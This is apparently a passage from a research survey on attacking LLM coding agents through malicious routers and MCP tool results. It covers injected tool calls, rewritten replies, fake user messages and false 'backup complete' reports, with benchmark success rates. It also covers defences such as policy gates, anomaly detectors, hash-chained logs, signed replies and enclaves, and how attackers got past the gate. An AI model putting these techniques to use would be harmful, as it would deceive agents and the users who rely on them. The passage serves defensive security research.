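The router altered replies in four ways, from crude to subtle: it replaced the whole reply, added a tool call, added a call and rewrote the explanation to match, or had a model generate a new reply that led up to the call. The agents were Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, all set to act without approval. None of them blocked any of the injected calls.

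Stricter settings did not help either. Claude Code's planning mode instructs the model only to read files, but the injected call came from the router, not the model. Some agents have a model review risky commands automatically, but the review requests went through the same router. The tests did not include the mode in which a person repeatedly approves actions, so they show how easily an unattended agent can be misled but provide little evidence about a supervised one.

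The injections were hard to notice from the results, because the share of tasks that Claude Code completed fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points across four language models. The agents always accepted an injection at a random turn, so better timing could not have raised the acceptance rate. Timing could still affect how much damage an injected call did and whether anyone found out.

Luo and colleagues studied a less visible harm, where the agent writes working code with a security flaw. Their router changes one part of the model's reply, then asks the same model to rewrite the surrounding text so that the reply looks consistent with the conversation history. They tested this with five models on 12 bug fixes for Django, a widely used web framework. The code failed a hidden security test in 69.0% of the attacked runs, compared with 10.5% of normal ones, and still passed its ordinary tests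 in 51.7%. On a larger set of programming problems, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the ordinary tests had the flaw.

They also used a benchmark of general agent tasks, in which the attacker tries to make the agent do something the user didn't ask for.

| Attack | Share of tasks in which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection through what the agent observes | 28.1% |
| Prompt injection in the user's request | 42.6% |
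| Router changes the model's reply | 89.1% |
| Router changes the request before the model reads it | 98.9% |

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with prompt injection is uneven, because an attacker who changes the reply doesn't have to persuade the model of anything. The method in the last row comes closest to giving the agent a false observation, since the model itself responds to altered text. It did less well on code, causing the security flaw in 55.6% of the Django runs and in none of the larger set of problems.

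Luo and colleagues also say that nobody can detect such changes afterwards, but in their own results, a statistical test that compares a model's replies with genuine ones flagged 54.2% of the runs with rewritten replies, at a significance level of 5%. Rewriting the text also takes an extra request to the model, which roughly doubles token use on that turn and could expose the router.

### False results from tools

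Agents often connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for describing tools and exchanging data with them. Whoever runs an MCP server decides what its tools return, so a malicious operator can alter those results much as an interceptor between the tool and the agent could. But the operator has no control over other servers' tools and, unlike a router, does not receive the whole conversation.

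Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested ten language models in 2,000 attack scenarios with working tools. The attacks succeeded 40.35% of the time on average. Many of the 12 attack types used misleading tool names or descriptions, but two relied only on a false tool result. One disguised the result as a new message from the user and succeeded 45.7% of the time. The other returned a fake error message with instructions the agent supposedly had to follow, and succeeded 39.2% of the time.

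The benchmark separately tests indirect prompt injection, in which a benign tool fetches a document containing a malicious instruction. This attack succeeded 20% of the time. Attacks that controlled the tool succeeded about twice as often on average, but results varied widely by model. The fake user message succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 91.8% of the time and against GPT-5 0.3% of the time, although GPT-5 followed the instruction in the document 30% of the time. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for the models in use in late 2026.

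All of these false results contain instructions, which a model can learn to distrust. The false backup report contains only a false statement that looks like ordinary tool output, so the model has no reason to refuse it.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) presents a detector for attacks that include false facts, such as a server changing "true" to "false" in the result of a safety check. The detector converts the inputs and results of each tool call into numbers that represent their meaning, then classifies the whole session. In one test, it caught 82% of 77 sessions in which the attacker had falsified only the results, and 37% of 57 sessions in which the attacker had changed only the inputs. About 11% of normal sessions set off a false alarm.

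The detector needed the content of the messages to work well. A version that used only the tools' names, the length of their results and a code for their inputs ranked a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the content, the figure rose to about 92%, but it was only 76% on a second dataset.

The 82% may be too high for a case like the backup. Zavrak suggests that changes to inputs were hard to detect because a different file path, for example, looks like normal variation. The word "complete" in place of "incomplete" looks normal too. The attacked sessions also all came from one language model, while the normal ones came from eight, so the detector may have partly learned to recognize that model's style. It also classifies a session only after it has ended, when the photos are already gone.

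### How false text differs from false images

An attacker usually needs a gradient from the victim's network, or from a substitute, to fool an image-based agent with small changes to its input. An attacker who changes a tool's result can write the false text directly, such as "backup complete". Because the language model is meant to understand ordinary language, the attacker can usually predict its response without knowing any of its parameters.

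Text also has no natural equivalent of the perturbation bound. Limiting brightness changes keeps an altered picture close to the original, but limiting the number of changed characters would not keep a sentence close to its original meaning. Removing "in" from "incomplete" changes two characters and reverses the meaning, while a complete rewording can leave it intact. In practice, the attacker is limited to messages that the software can read and whose content is believable. Luo and colleagues, for instance, restrict their attacker to messages in a valid format.

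An attacker also has more time to alter what a language-model agent observes than to alter OpenPilot's camera frames. OpenPilot receives a new frame every 50 milliseconds, whereas a language model's typical reply took 17.8 seconds in one of Luo and colleagues' tests. An extra second would be hard to notice, and in that time the attacker could have another language model write the false text.

### Checks on the user's computer

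Liu and colleagues tested three defences that users can set up without a provider's help. The first, a policy gate, blocks by default and lets commands download only from approved websites and install only approved packages. The second, anomaly screening, scores each tool call for suspicious features. The third is a log. Crosley reports the results for the first two, which were tested on examples that Liu and colleagues generated themselves.

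| Defence | Changed commands caught | Swapped packages caught | Injections behind a trigger caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | not tested | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |

The gate stopped every attacker who didn't know about it, but those who did got past it every time by putting their code on an approved website or in a file already on the computer. The screening would raise about 20 false alarms a day for an agent that makes 300 daily tool calls. With the false-alarm rate held to 1%, it caught 43.5% of the changed commands and almost none of the swapped packages.

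A similar list of approved websites and packages did much worse in tests by Fu and colleagues, stopping only 31% to 44% of the injected calls. This was probably because many of their injected calls did harm without downloading or installing anything, for example by writing faulty code into a file. Between 30% and 44% of the calls the list blocked were harmless. They also had a separate language model review each call over a direct connection that bypassed the router. This stopped 39% to 64% of the injected calls, depending on the reviewer and the type of injection.

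These checks can't compare the tool call with what the model wrote, because the user's computer never receives the original. They can only detect whether a command looks dangerous. In the backup example, the user has asked for the photos to be deleted, so the command looks legitimate.

The log keeps a copy of each request and reply, along with the router's address, and takes about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. New entries can be added, but changing an old one leaves evidence. A common way to ensure this is to have each entry store a hash of the previous one, which is a short fingerprint computed from its data. The log doesn't prevent attacks, but after an incident it helps the user work out which sessions and credentials passed through a suspect router. It can't show that the router changed a reply unless the provider kept a record of the original.

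### Signed replies and sealed routers

If the provider signed its replies, the software could check that nobody had changed them. A signature over the entire message would fail too often, because honest routers reformat messages, for instance by reordering their fields. Luo and colleagues therefore sign only the parts that determine what the agent does:

1. A small program next to the agent signs each outgoing request, and a gateway at the provider checks the signature.
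2. When the model replies, the gateway extracts the tool calls in order, with their names and inputs, and the reason the reply ended. It puts them into a standard form that doesn't depend on spacing or field order.
3. The gateway signs a record that contains the session, the turn, a hash of the request and a hash of the extracted parts.
4. The program next to the agent computes the same hashes from what it sent and received. It lets the agent act only if they match the signed record.

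The session and turn numbers prevent a router from replaying an old reply. If a router removes the signature, the program rejects the reply, because it is set in advance to require signatures from this provider.

In Luo and colleagues' tests, the scheme rejected every altered reply and none of the 694 genuine ones, and added about 3 milliseconds per request. They did not test it on replies that arrive in pieces or on conversions between providers' formats. A router can still refuse to forward messages, but the user would notice. The explanatory text in a reply remains unsigned, so a router could still mislead a person who relies on it. The program also has to get the provider's key from somewhere the router doesn't control. Above all, providers have to adopt the scheme, and Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls.

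A router can still read passwords in signed traffic. Luo and colleagues add optional encryption that leaves readable only what the router needs for forwarding. The system by Xie and colleagues also hides the traffic, without requiring anything from the provider. It runs the part of the router that handles messages in an enclave, an area of the processor that even the computer's owner can't read or modify. The hardware certifies which program is running there, and the user's software checks the certification before sending anything.

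The enclave blocked all four types of attack that Liu and colleagues had described, including credential theft, and added about 6 milliseconds per request. Its trusted program has 851 lines, few enough for outsiders to inspect. But the router's operator has to install it, and it protects traffic only if the processor has no flaw that leaks or alters the enclave's contents.

Neither system can tell whether a tool's result is true. If an attacker changes the backup tool's result from "incomplete" to "complete" before it reaches the agent's software, the software signs the false report and sends it on. The model then orders the deletion, the provider signs that order, and every signature is valid. To prevent this, the backup tool would have to sign its own results, as a sensor can sign its readings, but that would not stop an attacker who runs the tool.
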